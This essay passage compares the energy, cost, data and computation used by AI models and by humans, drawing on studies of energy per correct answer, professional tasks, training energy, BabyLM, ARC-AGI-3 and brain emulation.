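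The kind of question affects energy use more than the measurement boundary does. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that open models used an average of 4,625 joules, or 1.3 Wh, to solve a problem by reasoning, 25 times as much as for a conversational reply. The reasoning answers had ten times as many tokens, and each token took more energy because fewer requests fit in a batch when answers are long. These figures include only the energy used by the chips.

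The energy needed to complete a task with a chatbot includes what a person uses to read and check the answer. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, about as much as a chatbot answer that takes 0.34 Wh. If a person spends one minute reading the answer and five checking it, the total is 8,400 joules, of which the machine accounts for only 15%. If that person could have answered unaided in five minutes, they would have used 6,000 joules, less than with the chatbot.

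### Energy per correct answer

The measures so far count a wrong answer the same as a right one. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* argues that energy per token can be compared between systems only at a fixed output quality and service speed. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) divides the energy used in all attempts at a task, from start to finish, by the number of attempts that pass a check. The result is undefined for a model that never succeeds, however little energy it uses per token.

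Yang and Armour's main study, from October 2026, measured energy and quality together. They tested 86 models with publicly downloadable parameters, released between July 2024 and August 2026, on mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and using software tools. Many could run with or without written reasoning, making 134 configurations in all. Each machine always had more requests waiting than it could handle, so batches were as large as the software allowed. Yang and Armour measured the chips' energy use while the models worked on the actual test questions.

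In 18 to 24% of configuration pairs, the configuration that wrote more tokens used less energy, so token counts, which people often use to estimate a model's energy use, gave the wrong order. Two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy. Most configurations were also far from the best available trade-off between score and energy. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 across the tests, while Gemma-4-26B without reasoning scored 79.5 using one twenty-seventh of the energy.

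Turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by only 4.5 points. The score fell in 8 of 44 cases, partly because the models reached their token limit before finishing. Raising the limit improved scores in mathematics and coding but took up to 6.1 times as much energy.

The mathematics test can be roughly compared with human performance because its problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Configurations that got at least 80% right used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer. A contestant has three hours for 15 problems, and the brain uses 60 Wh in that time. Few contestants get 12 right, but one who does also scores 80% and uses 5 Wh per correct answer.

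| What counts | Energy per correct answer at a score of 80% or more |
|---|---|
| Contestant, only what thinking adds | 0.25 Wh |
| Contestant, whole brain | 5 Wh |
| Contestant, whole body | 25 Wh |
| Best configuration, chips only | 1.5 Wh |
| Worst configuration, chips only | 50 Wh |

The best configuration uses a third as much energy as the human contestant's brain, and would still use less if the rest of the data centre added 70%. The worst uses twice as much as the contestant's whole body. A marker can check both human and machine answers in seconds, so this comparison avoids most disputes about quality.

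A related measure, intelligence per watt, divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws. A chip that takes twice as long at the same power and accuracy therefore gets the same score, despite using twice the energy. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed the measure in 2025 and tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, mostly with one request at a time, which suits a model running on someone's own laptop.

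Dividing the score by energy instead of power solves that problem, but the ratio can still favor a model that gets most questions wrong. Suppose one model answers 30% of questions correctly at 10 joules per attempt and another answers 90% correctly at 60 joules. The first uses 33 joules per correct answer and the second uses 67, so the first looks twice as efficient. Yang and Armour therefore report score and energy separately.

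### Whole jobs

Exam questions are much shorter than most paid work. Zeinali and colleagues measured the energy AI systems used on 220 professional tasks from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks cover 44 occupations and include preparing accounts for a concert tour and turning an investigator's notes into a report. An expert had already done each task and recorded how long it took. Another AI model then compared the machine's work with the expert's, with both unlabeled, and the machine succeeded if its work was judged better or equal.

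GLM 5.2, the strongest of the five models tested, used an average of 0.43 million joules (119 Wh) per task, including the energy used in failed attempts. When occupations are weighted by economic size, the model saved 3.8 expert hours per million joules, or 73 Wh per hour saved. In an hour, an expert's brain uses 20 Wh and the whole body uses 100 Wh. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, saved about two-thirds as much time in total but used 26 Wh per hour saved.

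The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. GLM 5.2's energy per successful task is its energy per attempt divided by its success rate. This can be compared with the expert's time on the tasks where GLM 5.2 succeeded.

| Work | GLM 5.2's success rate | GLM 5.2, per success | Expert's brain | Expert's brain and a 30-watt laptop | Expert's whole body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 80% | 123 Wh | 73 Wh | 184 Wh | 367 Wh |
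| Engineering | 69% | 199 Wh | 122 Wh | 306 Wh | 611 Wh |
| Law | 60% | 171 Wh | 26 Wh | 66 Wh | 131 Wh |
| Office administration | 38% | 440 Wh | 66 Wh | 165 Wh | 330 Wh |

In all 13 groups of occupations, the machine used more energy per success than the expert's brain. In four of them (law, office administration, healthcare and sales), it also used more than the expert's whole body. Failed attempts explain much of this. An attempt at office work took 1.7 times as much energy as one at software development, but a success took 3.6 times as much.

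These results are rough. Some groups contain only five tasks, human experts agreed with 23 of the 32 AI judge decisions they reviewed, and the measurements leave out cooling. The results do fit the little other data available on long tasks. GLM 5.2 used 99 Wh per attempt at software work, which is within Bahi's range of 60 to 290 Wh for a job given to a coding agent, though that range comes from the usage logs of only two people.

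The energy used per hour saved also depends on which experts the model is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 matched experts who could use AI about half as often as it matched experts who could not, and the experts with AI needed 23% less time. Compared with the experts who had AI, the model used 207 Wh for each hour it saved, twice what a person's whole body uses in an hour. Letting the model try four times and counting its best attempt quadrupled the energy but raised the value of the work by only 26%.

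The comparison also misses any energy that the finished work uses later. If a machine writes a program that works but runs 10% slower than an expert's, the extra electricity may be trivial if the program runs once, but on thousands of servers it could exceed the energy that either the machine or the expert used to write the program.

### Comparing emissions

Other researchers compare greenhouse gas emissions, which makes it easier to include sources such as heating and transport. Tomlinson and colleagues did this for writing a 250-word page and drawing an illustration.

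"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" compares the emissions from writing a page of text. For the machine, it adds the emissions from running one query to a share of the emissions from training the model. The total is 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for ChatGPT and 1.6 grams for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. For the person, it counts the average emissions of a resident of the United States or India, from all activities, over the 50 minutes that a page takes. The total is about 1,400 grams for the American and 180 grams for the Indian.

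Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page than a human writer. Their per-query figures give ratios of about 80 to 900, so the published range seems somewhat too high. For illustrations, they divided a typical fee of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50 to estimate 3.2 hours of human work. On that estimate, AI emitted 310 to 2,900 times less carbon than a human illustrator.

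The person who uses the machine has emissions too. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and four seconds waiting accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI. Including those 30 grams lowers the American ratio for ChatGPT to about 44. If the AI's page also takes ten minutes longer to check than a person's, the ratio falls to about 4. Tomlinson and colleagues left out revision because both kinds of text need it, but the result depends heavily on whether both need the same amount.

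*MADP* (2026), a comparison of ways to process 100,000 invoices a year, includes the office building in the energy used by human workers. It assigns each worker 10 square metres of building at 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. Over 220 working days, that is 7.3 kilowatt-hours a day, or 45 times what a brain uses in eight hours, so the brain's efficiency hardly affects the result. It assigns each AI query 0.5 watt-hours, plus 0.25 for the data centre, which makes one worker's daily share of the building equal to about 9,700 queries.

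### The person would be alive anyway

One objection to these ratios is that a writer who hands a page to ChatGPT still eats, heats a home and travels, so the 1,400 grams are still emitted. If the writer switches off a laptop for those 50 minutes, that saves the 27 grams that Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to it. If the writer uses the laptop for something else, nothing is saved and the AI adds its 2.2 grams.

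Energy per completed task also depends on whether the machine's idle power is counted. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) counts only power above the computer's idle level in its main results, then checks them against the power of the whole system, with and without idle power.

But over the long run, millions of extra prompts a day lead companies to build data centres, even though a single extra prompt doesn't. The energy the new machines use while idle is then part of what the prompts add. Demand for answers doesn't create more people in the same way. It therefore seems right to count nearly all of the machine's energy, but only the energy that thinking adds for the person, when predicting how AI will change total energy use. By that standard, an expert who writes software for 3.7 hours adds about 4 Wh, plus 110 Wh for the laptop, and GLM 5.2 adds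 123 Wh.

The benefit of using AI is the time it frees. An expert who saves three hours can use them to do another job. Total energy use then rises, but the energy per finished job, including the energy needed to keep the expert alive, may fall.

Greater efficiency can also lead people to ask for many more answers. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for five short answers a day, the average power would be 0.07 gigawatts. If each asked for 20 short answers and gave a coding agent ten jobs a day, it would be 63 gigawatts, close to the projected average for all the world's data centres in 2026. A 33-fold improvement like Google's would reduce that to about 2 gigawatts if people didn't respond by delegating more.

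*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates the combined effect with a model of the world economy and climate. In its projections, AI raises total emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. Part of the increase comes from computing, and the rest comes from growth, as a more productive economy uses more energy and automation increases the use of machines and robots. The size of the effect depends on assumptions about how far AI will transform the economy, which cannot be derived from measurements of energy per answer.

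## The energy, data and experience that learning takes

Energy per finished task leaves out the energy it took to make a person or machine able to do the task. Altman raised this point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about the energy behind ChatGPT. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, counting about 20 years of food. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Futurism quotes Altman calling it "unfair" to compare the energy of training a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.

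Altman was right on that point. Developers train a model once, while answering a question takes a moment, so a fair comparison matches a model's training with a person's upbringing, or a model's answer with a person's answer. Altman then compared answers, so his calculation left out the food a person eats over 20 years of growing up.

The remark drew criticism anyway. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic objected similarly in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), which the Turkish site Kritik Bakis republished. Wong argues that people live their lives and nobody "trains" them, and that the real problem with AI's energy use is its effect on the climate.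 Wong also says that a brain uses much less energy than a model on a simple query. That holds for questions a person can answer within about a minute, which is how long a 20-watt brain takes to use 0.34 Wh.

### Twenty years of food

A body that runs on 100 watts uses 0.1 × 24 × 365 = 876 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years. The brain, at 20 watts, uses 3.5 MWh of that. A small child's body uses less than 100 watts, but a larger share goes to the brain than in an adult, so the figure for the brain is probably more accurate than the one for the whole body.

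Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 310,000 MWh. The calculation starts from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips:

246 million hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = about 310 GWh.

The factor of 2.03 covers the other hardware in the data centre, and 1.2 covers cooling and power conversion. The factor of 0.75 is roughly the average share of their maximum power that chips draw during training. The chip-hours are the least certain part of the estimate, because Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's vague public statements.

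Meta and DeepSeek have published chip-hours for the models they released in 2024. Applying Epoch AI's factors to those figures gives all three the same boundary.

| Model | Chip-hours | Training energy | People fed for 20 years on the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 3.6 GWh | 200 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 31 million | 39 GWh | 2,250 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | 310 GWh | 17,700 |

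Olin-Ammentorp finds that the first 25 years of a human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, a fortieth the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model.

The comparison depends as much on which of a person's energy uses are counted as on which model is chosen. If only the brain's energy is counted, training Grok 4 took as much as 88,000 upbringings. But a child also needs a heated home, transport and everything else that a modern society supplies. The average American accounts for about 81 MWh a year, or 1,600 MWh over a 20-year upbringing. By that measure, training Grok 4 took the same energy as 190 upbringings.

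The energy count for a model can also include the work that came before its final training run, such as experiments, failed attempts and models that were never released. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If xAI's share was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh. A rough human equivalent would be to include the energy used to train students who never practise their profession.

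### Dividing the cost by the use

A company can run any number of copies of a trained model, whereas a person's education is used in only one career. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and spends five minutes on each question would answer 960,000 questions. Dividing the 17.5 MWh used in that person's upbringing by this number gives 18 Wh per answer, in addition to the 8.3 Wh the body uses while the person thinks.

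The training energy behind each answer depends on how much people use the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. A model that took 310 GWh to train and answered prompts at that rate for a year would spread that energy over about 900 billion answers.

| Answers the model gives before its developer replaces it | Training energy per answer |
|---|---|
| 960,000, as many as one person in a career | 323,000 Wh |
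| 17 billion | 18 Wh, the same as a person's upbringing |
| 900 billion | 0.34 Wh |

At ChatGPT's rate of use, the model would give more than 17 billion answers within a week. Counting all of its development, not just the final training run, would raise the last figure to at least 1.4 Wh, still far below 18 Wh. Using a different method, Ostrovsky reaches a similar magnitude, estimating that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

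So Altman didn't need to leave training out of the comparison. Including training roughly doubles the energy per answer for a model with hundreds of millions of users, while including upbringing roughly triples it for a person. The result would be different for a model that a company trains for its own 500 employees. If each employee asked 20 questions a day over a year of 220 working days, training a model like Grok 4 would add about 140,000 Wh to each answer.

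A person's schooling also stays useful for decades, whereas developers often replace a leading model within a year and train its successor at great expense. Adding to that schooling takes little energy. Olin-Ammentorp calculates the energy used in human learning as the body's 100 watts multiplied by the time it takes, so a night's sleep that fixes the day's lessons in memory uses less than a kilowatt-hour. A chatbot can use a new fact if somebody puts it in the prompt, but changing what the model itself has learned takes further training.

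### Ancestors, teachers and authors

If each of Altman's 100 billion ancestors had used 17.5 MWh, the total would be 1.75 × 10^12 MWh. Dividing that among the 8 billion people now alive gives each about 220 MWh, 12 times the energy in their own 20 years of food, though many of those ancestors died as infants and used less. But the same ancestors also produced the engineers who build AI and the language that models learn. Anyone who counts the ancestors' energy for people has to count it for machines too, and it is much larger than any difference between the two.

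Teachers add little to the energy that a child's learning takes. If a child spends 1,000 hours a year in class for 13 years, a teacher's body uses 1,300 kilowatt-hours in that time. Divided among a class of 25, that is 52 kilowatt-hours per pupil, or 0.3% of the energy in the pupil's food. In money, however, teaching costs more than food because of teachers' salaries.

The training text adds more to the machine's energy total, because people used energy to write it. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 28 trillion words. At the 300 words an hour that Tomlinson and colleagues assumed for authors, a person's body uses 1,200 joules per word, so writing all that text would have taken about 9,200 GWh, 30 times the energy of training Grok 4. This estimate is high because people type much of the web faster than 300 words an hour, many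 pages are copies of others, and developers now use models to write part of the training text.

Which contributions to count depends on the decision. A company choosing between training a model and training staff can ignore the contributions of human ancestors and of everything already written, because its choice doesn't change them. It should count the work of teachers and of the experts whom AI developers pay to write new examples and grade answers. Someone asking how much human effort went into a model should also include the work of writing the existing text, divided among all the models and people that have learned from it.

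### A lifetime of computation

The energy used in learning depends on both the hardware and how efficiently the system learns. Counting computation instead isolates the learning, but a brain's operations are hard to count. At Carlsmith's preferred estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) of brain activity come to 10^24 FLOP. His full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

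Developers of leading closed models seldom reveal how much computation they use, but Anthropic made an exception in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on how companies might jointly slow AI development, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that training most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP. Many took far less, according to a Chinese report on the article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

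The machine's total computation is therefore at most about 100 times a human lifetime's, using the central estimate for the brain. The two are equal on the highest estimate, and the machine may use 10,000 times as much on the lowest. The energy gap is wider because brains use less energy per operation. Performing 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips running as well as Meta's did would take about 90 GWh, which is 3,400 times the energy a human body uses in 30 years and 17,000 times what the brain alone uses.

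The ratio of 100 also compares learners with different skills. A trained Claude model can write in dozens of human languages and code in most common programming languages, which no 30-year-old can do. But language models have never had to learn to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, a skill most 30-year-olds have.

Better training methods change this ratio quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap at any fixed level of ability would close in about 2.6 years. In practice, developers use most of the gain to make stronger models, so their training runs don't shrink nearly that much.

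The speed-up varies from model to model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, attributes a huge improvement to the Transformer, which replaced an older network design, the LSTM, in language models around 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so small experiments understate it. Another gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text.

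Some of the recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which developers use after training a model to predict text. The model attempts tasks, and its successful attempts strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Kaplan's comparison of three successive Claude models, reported by IT之家, shows how much this second stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index of ability. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so the rise doesn't reflect better methods alone.

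Counting evolution as training would greatly increase the computation on the human side of the comparison. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biology, estimated that all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed about 10^41 FLOP. She multiplied some 10^21 small animals alive at a time by 10^4 FLOP/s each and by the billion years or so since neurons appeared. The total is 10^15 times the largest training run consistent with Kaplan's statement about most Claude models. It seems a poor measure of what a person's learning takes, since most of those animals were tiny worms. Evolution also resembles the search for a good learning method more than it resembles learning, and the machine equivalent of that search is decades of research.

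### Words heard and tokens read

The gap is widest in text. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so even a child in a talkative household hears fewer than 100 million by age 13. Qwen3 was trained on 28 trillion words, 280,000 times that many. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train models on 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, from sources including transcribed speech, children's books and subtitles. One test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*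 (2023) that the best entries had a higher average score across the tests than Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. On the sentence pairs, the winner chose the grammatical sentence about 85% of the time, compared with about 89% for people.

BabyLM shows that models can learn grammar, at least, without trillions of words of text. But its tests measure only grammar and fairly simple understanding, and a model can pass them without being able to draft a contract or find a bug in a program. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the additional text used to train larger models was wasted.

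The winners used more computation to learn from limited data. They trained their models on the same 100 million words hundreds of times, while no child goes through the same text that often. In the 2024 competition, entries trained with more FLOP tended to score higher. From 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Presenting easy sentences before hard ones, as adults do for small children, brought little benefit in the first competition.

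Perhaps the word count leaves out most of what a child learns from. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. The estimate is easy to reproduce with the lower figure for the optic nerve, 10 million bits per second from each eye. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so

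2 eyes × 10^7 bits per second × 5.8 × 10^7 seconds ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^14 bytes.

At four bytes per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens also come to 1.4 × 10^14 bytes, so by this measure the child has no advantage in sample efficiency.

Bytes are a poor unit for this purpose, though, since a child looking at a nursery wall receives millions of bits a second and learns very little. Children born blind receive no visual data, yet most learn to talk at close to the usual age and end up speaking normally. Sight therefore can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn grammar, though it may well explain why they understand falling cups and closed doors so early.

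Experiments support a modest role for vision in language learning. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Given a word and four pictures, the model picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a small, ordinary sample of experience is enough for a model to link some words to things. But in BabyLM's 2024 contest for models that learn from images and text together, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models.

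The other candidate is what a child is born with. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring that evolution selected, and much less to clever learning. A foal that walks within hours of birth hasn't had time to learn how from scratch. But the human genome is too short to specify a finished brain. Its 3.1 billion letters, at 2 bits each, hold less than 0.8 billion bytes, about 1/75,000 of Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate for what the synapses store. Genes could supply general wiring patterns, instincts about what to attend to, and a good learning rule, but a child would still have to learn a vocabulary.

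In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, who studies how children learn language, lists inherited knowledge, the senses and conversation as possible explanations for this data gap. Conversation deserves more attention than it gets in this dispute. A child can ask what a word means and hear an answer to that question, whereas a model in its first stage of training processes whatever text comes next. Nobody has yet shown how much each factor contributes, and the 280,000-fold difference in words reflects the different circumstances in which children and models develop as much as their different learning methods.

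### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency of this kind. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that plays chess well after a hundred million practice games may be less intelligent than a person who plays passably after twenty. Chollet's "skill-acquisition efficiency" is how much new skill a system gains across many tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from anything it had encountered before.

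Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests on this idea. Its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games played without instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, fall and block one another. They also rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

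The test measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to finish a level on first meeting it. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. For each level that an AI system completes,

score = (moves the human baseline needed ÷ moves the AI needed)².

ARC Prize scores a system on each level by dividing the number of moves in the human baseline by the number the system needs, then squaring the result. In its worked example, a system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring penalizes systems that try everything until something works. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% on a level. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's total can't exceed 100%.

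When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models failed almost completely. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different scores, based on an earlier and stricter human baseline. The scores were low more because the models left games unfinished than because they played slowly. A model that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then got stuck would have scored 6.7%.

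ARC Prize's claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two people out of about ten finished each one, not that a typical person finishes them all. In the table of public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end, and the public games are the easier ones. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Before ARC Prize changed the rule, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves. A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average visitor to the testing centre would get.

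### One performance, several efficiencies

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that level later in 2026. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The lower score came with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The higher score came with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

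A harness can account for much of a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0 on another. OpenAI's features aren't designed for these games, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence of general ability. But the efficiency still belongs to the model and its memory together, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which memory the model had.

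With OpenAI's features and the longest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%. In that run it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally uses about as many moves as a person, or fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games.

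By Chollet's definition, that is a strong result for the machine on experience, but the result on prior knowledge is unclear. Astra had read an enormous amount before it saw the first screen, and the human players had a lifetime of experience. Novel games are meant to make that background useless, but can't do so completely. The foundation suspects that leading models had trained on material resembling its two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code when nobody had mentioned it. Training on games similar to the new ones could in principle help in the same way.

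When thinking is free, a system can also use computation in place of experience. A player who can imagine the results of 1,000 moves needs to make fewer real ones. This can also lower the total cost, probably because fewer moves mean fewer paid requests. In the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 and scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at the longest reasoning setting.

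The 98.6% run cost $17,332, or $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games (or $12.78 per attempt), plus $5 for each game they finished. If people finish 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each game finished by a person costs about $35.

ARC Prize suggests comparing the machine's price with the energy the player's brain uses. A 20-watt brain uses 30 Wh in 90 minutes, and at 20 cents per kWh, one game's share of that energy costs 0.067 cents. Astra's $315 is 470,000 times as much. But Astra's figure is a commercial price that also covers chips, buildings, staff and any profit, while the brain's figure covers only energy. On Epoch AI's figures, training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 GWh, or 0.63 kWh per dollar. If Astra used the same amount of electricity per dollar, a game would take about 200 kWh. The actual amount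 is probably lower, since a customer's price includes more than the cost of running the chips.

| Resource | Person | GPT-6 Astra | Astra relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves per level, with the human baseline set at 100 | 100 | 48 | About half |
| Price per game attempted | $12.78 | $315 | 25 times |
| Price per game finished | About $35 | About $315 | 9 times |
| Energy per game (brain or data centre) | 3.3 Wh | Perhaps 200,000 Wh | Perhaps 60,000 times |

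On the same games, Astra is twice as efficient as the human baseline in the first row and tens of thousands of times less efficient in the last. Which row matters depends on which resource is scarce. A move in a video game costs nothing, so a company that wanted these games finished would hire people. But if each move were a week-long laboratory experiment or a test flight, halving the number of moves could easily be worth $315 of computing.

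## The cost of copying the brain's mechanisms

Mimicking human cognition can mean matching its results, reproducing its processes, or borrowing some of the brain's design principles. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra only to match the results, and its artificial neurons are drastically simplified versions of real ones. Reproducing the brain's processes would take far more energy on today's computers. Borrowing its design principles can save some energy.

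A whole brain emulation is a full reproduction of the brain's processes. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led a 2025 review of the field, explains that a language model imitates what people do, whereas an emulation has to copy the architecture that produces their behavior.

### What each level of detail costs

The more biological detail an emulation includes, the more computation it needs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described the possible levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. Participants in their workshop considered three levels the most plausible, and AI Impacts lists the roadmap's computing requirement for each. The table converts these requirements to power, first at 10^12 FLOP per joule, roughly what AI hardware sustains, and then at 10^11.

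| Level | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Power at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Power at 10^11 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When neurons fire, and the state of their synapses | 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 10 megawatts |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and ion flows in each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 100 terawatts |

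A megawatt is 50,000 times what a brain uses, and 10 terawatts is about half of what all of humanity uses.

The last column probably gives the better estimate for an H100. The chip's rated 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule applies to multiplying large tables of 16-bit numbers, which is most of what a language model does. A brain simulation consists largely of scattered updates to single synapses, which have to run on the chip's general-purpose circuits. These perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or about 10^11 per joule. At the R200's advertised 4-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, the three levels would fall to 40 kilowatts, 400 megawatts and 400 gigawatts. Four bits might be nearly enough to store a synapse's strength, but not to simulate ion flows, which requires adding up tiny changes thousands of times a second.

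Much of the jump from 10^18 to 10^22 comes from dividing each neuron into sections. The roadmap estimates that a model with a section for every synapse would need about 10^15 sections. Solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per section, or about 10^21 FLOP/s in total. The simpler Izhikevich model would cut this about a hundredfold. By its inventor's count, it also reproduces 21 features of real firing, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. But it doesn't represent the ion channels that cause neurons to fire, so it couldn't predict the effect of a drug that blocks a channel.

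An emulation also needs a body to control, but simulating one takes little computation by comparison. The roadmap suggests about 10^14 FLOP/s for a physically realistic simulation of some 600 muscles, which would draw 100 watts at 10^12 FLOP per joule.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan argue that an artificial superintelligence, a machine significantly more intelligent than people, would need more power than civilisation can supply. They reason as follows:

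1. A machine can equal human intelligence only by doing as much computation, of similar complexity, as a brain does. Clever programming offers no way around this.
2. A detailed brain simulation shows how much energy that computation takes on a computer.
3. A superintelligence has to outdo the combined intelligence of 8 billion people, because people think in groups.
4. It has to outdo them about threefold, since a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

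Their evidence for the energy cost comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and needed more than eight hours for one second of activity. Scaled up to the 10^11 neurons that Stiefel and Coggan assume for a person, the power is 2.7 gigawatts. They put this at 9 × 10^8 times the brain's power, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. The result, 2.7 × 10^13, is the factor f in what they call the Erasi equation (for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence):

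Multiplying the brain's power, E(brain) = 12 watts, by f = 2.7 × 10^13, G = 8 × 10^9 and s = 3 gives E(ASI) = 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

G is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and s is the margin. To outdo everyone on Earth, the machine would need about 2% of the Sun's total output. Even to outdo one person, it would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan hope someone will find a unit of biological computation, the bioflop, which would let them calculate f without relying on a simulation.

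Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values, and the single-person answer is very sensitive to them. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the published ratio. They also acknowledge that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, which they say would reduce the problem but not solve it. The result also depends on the hardware. The Blue Brain machine performed only 5.4 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, about an eighteenth of what an H100's general-purpose circuits do.

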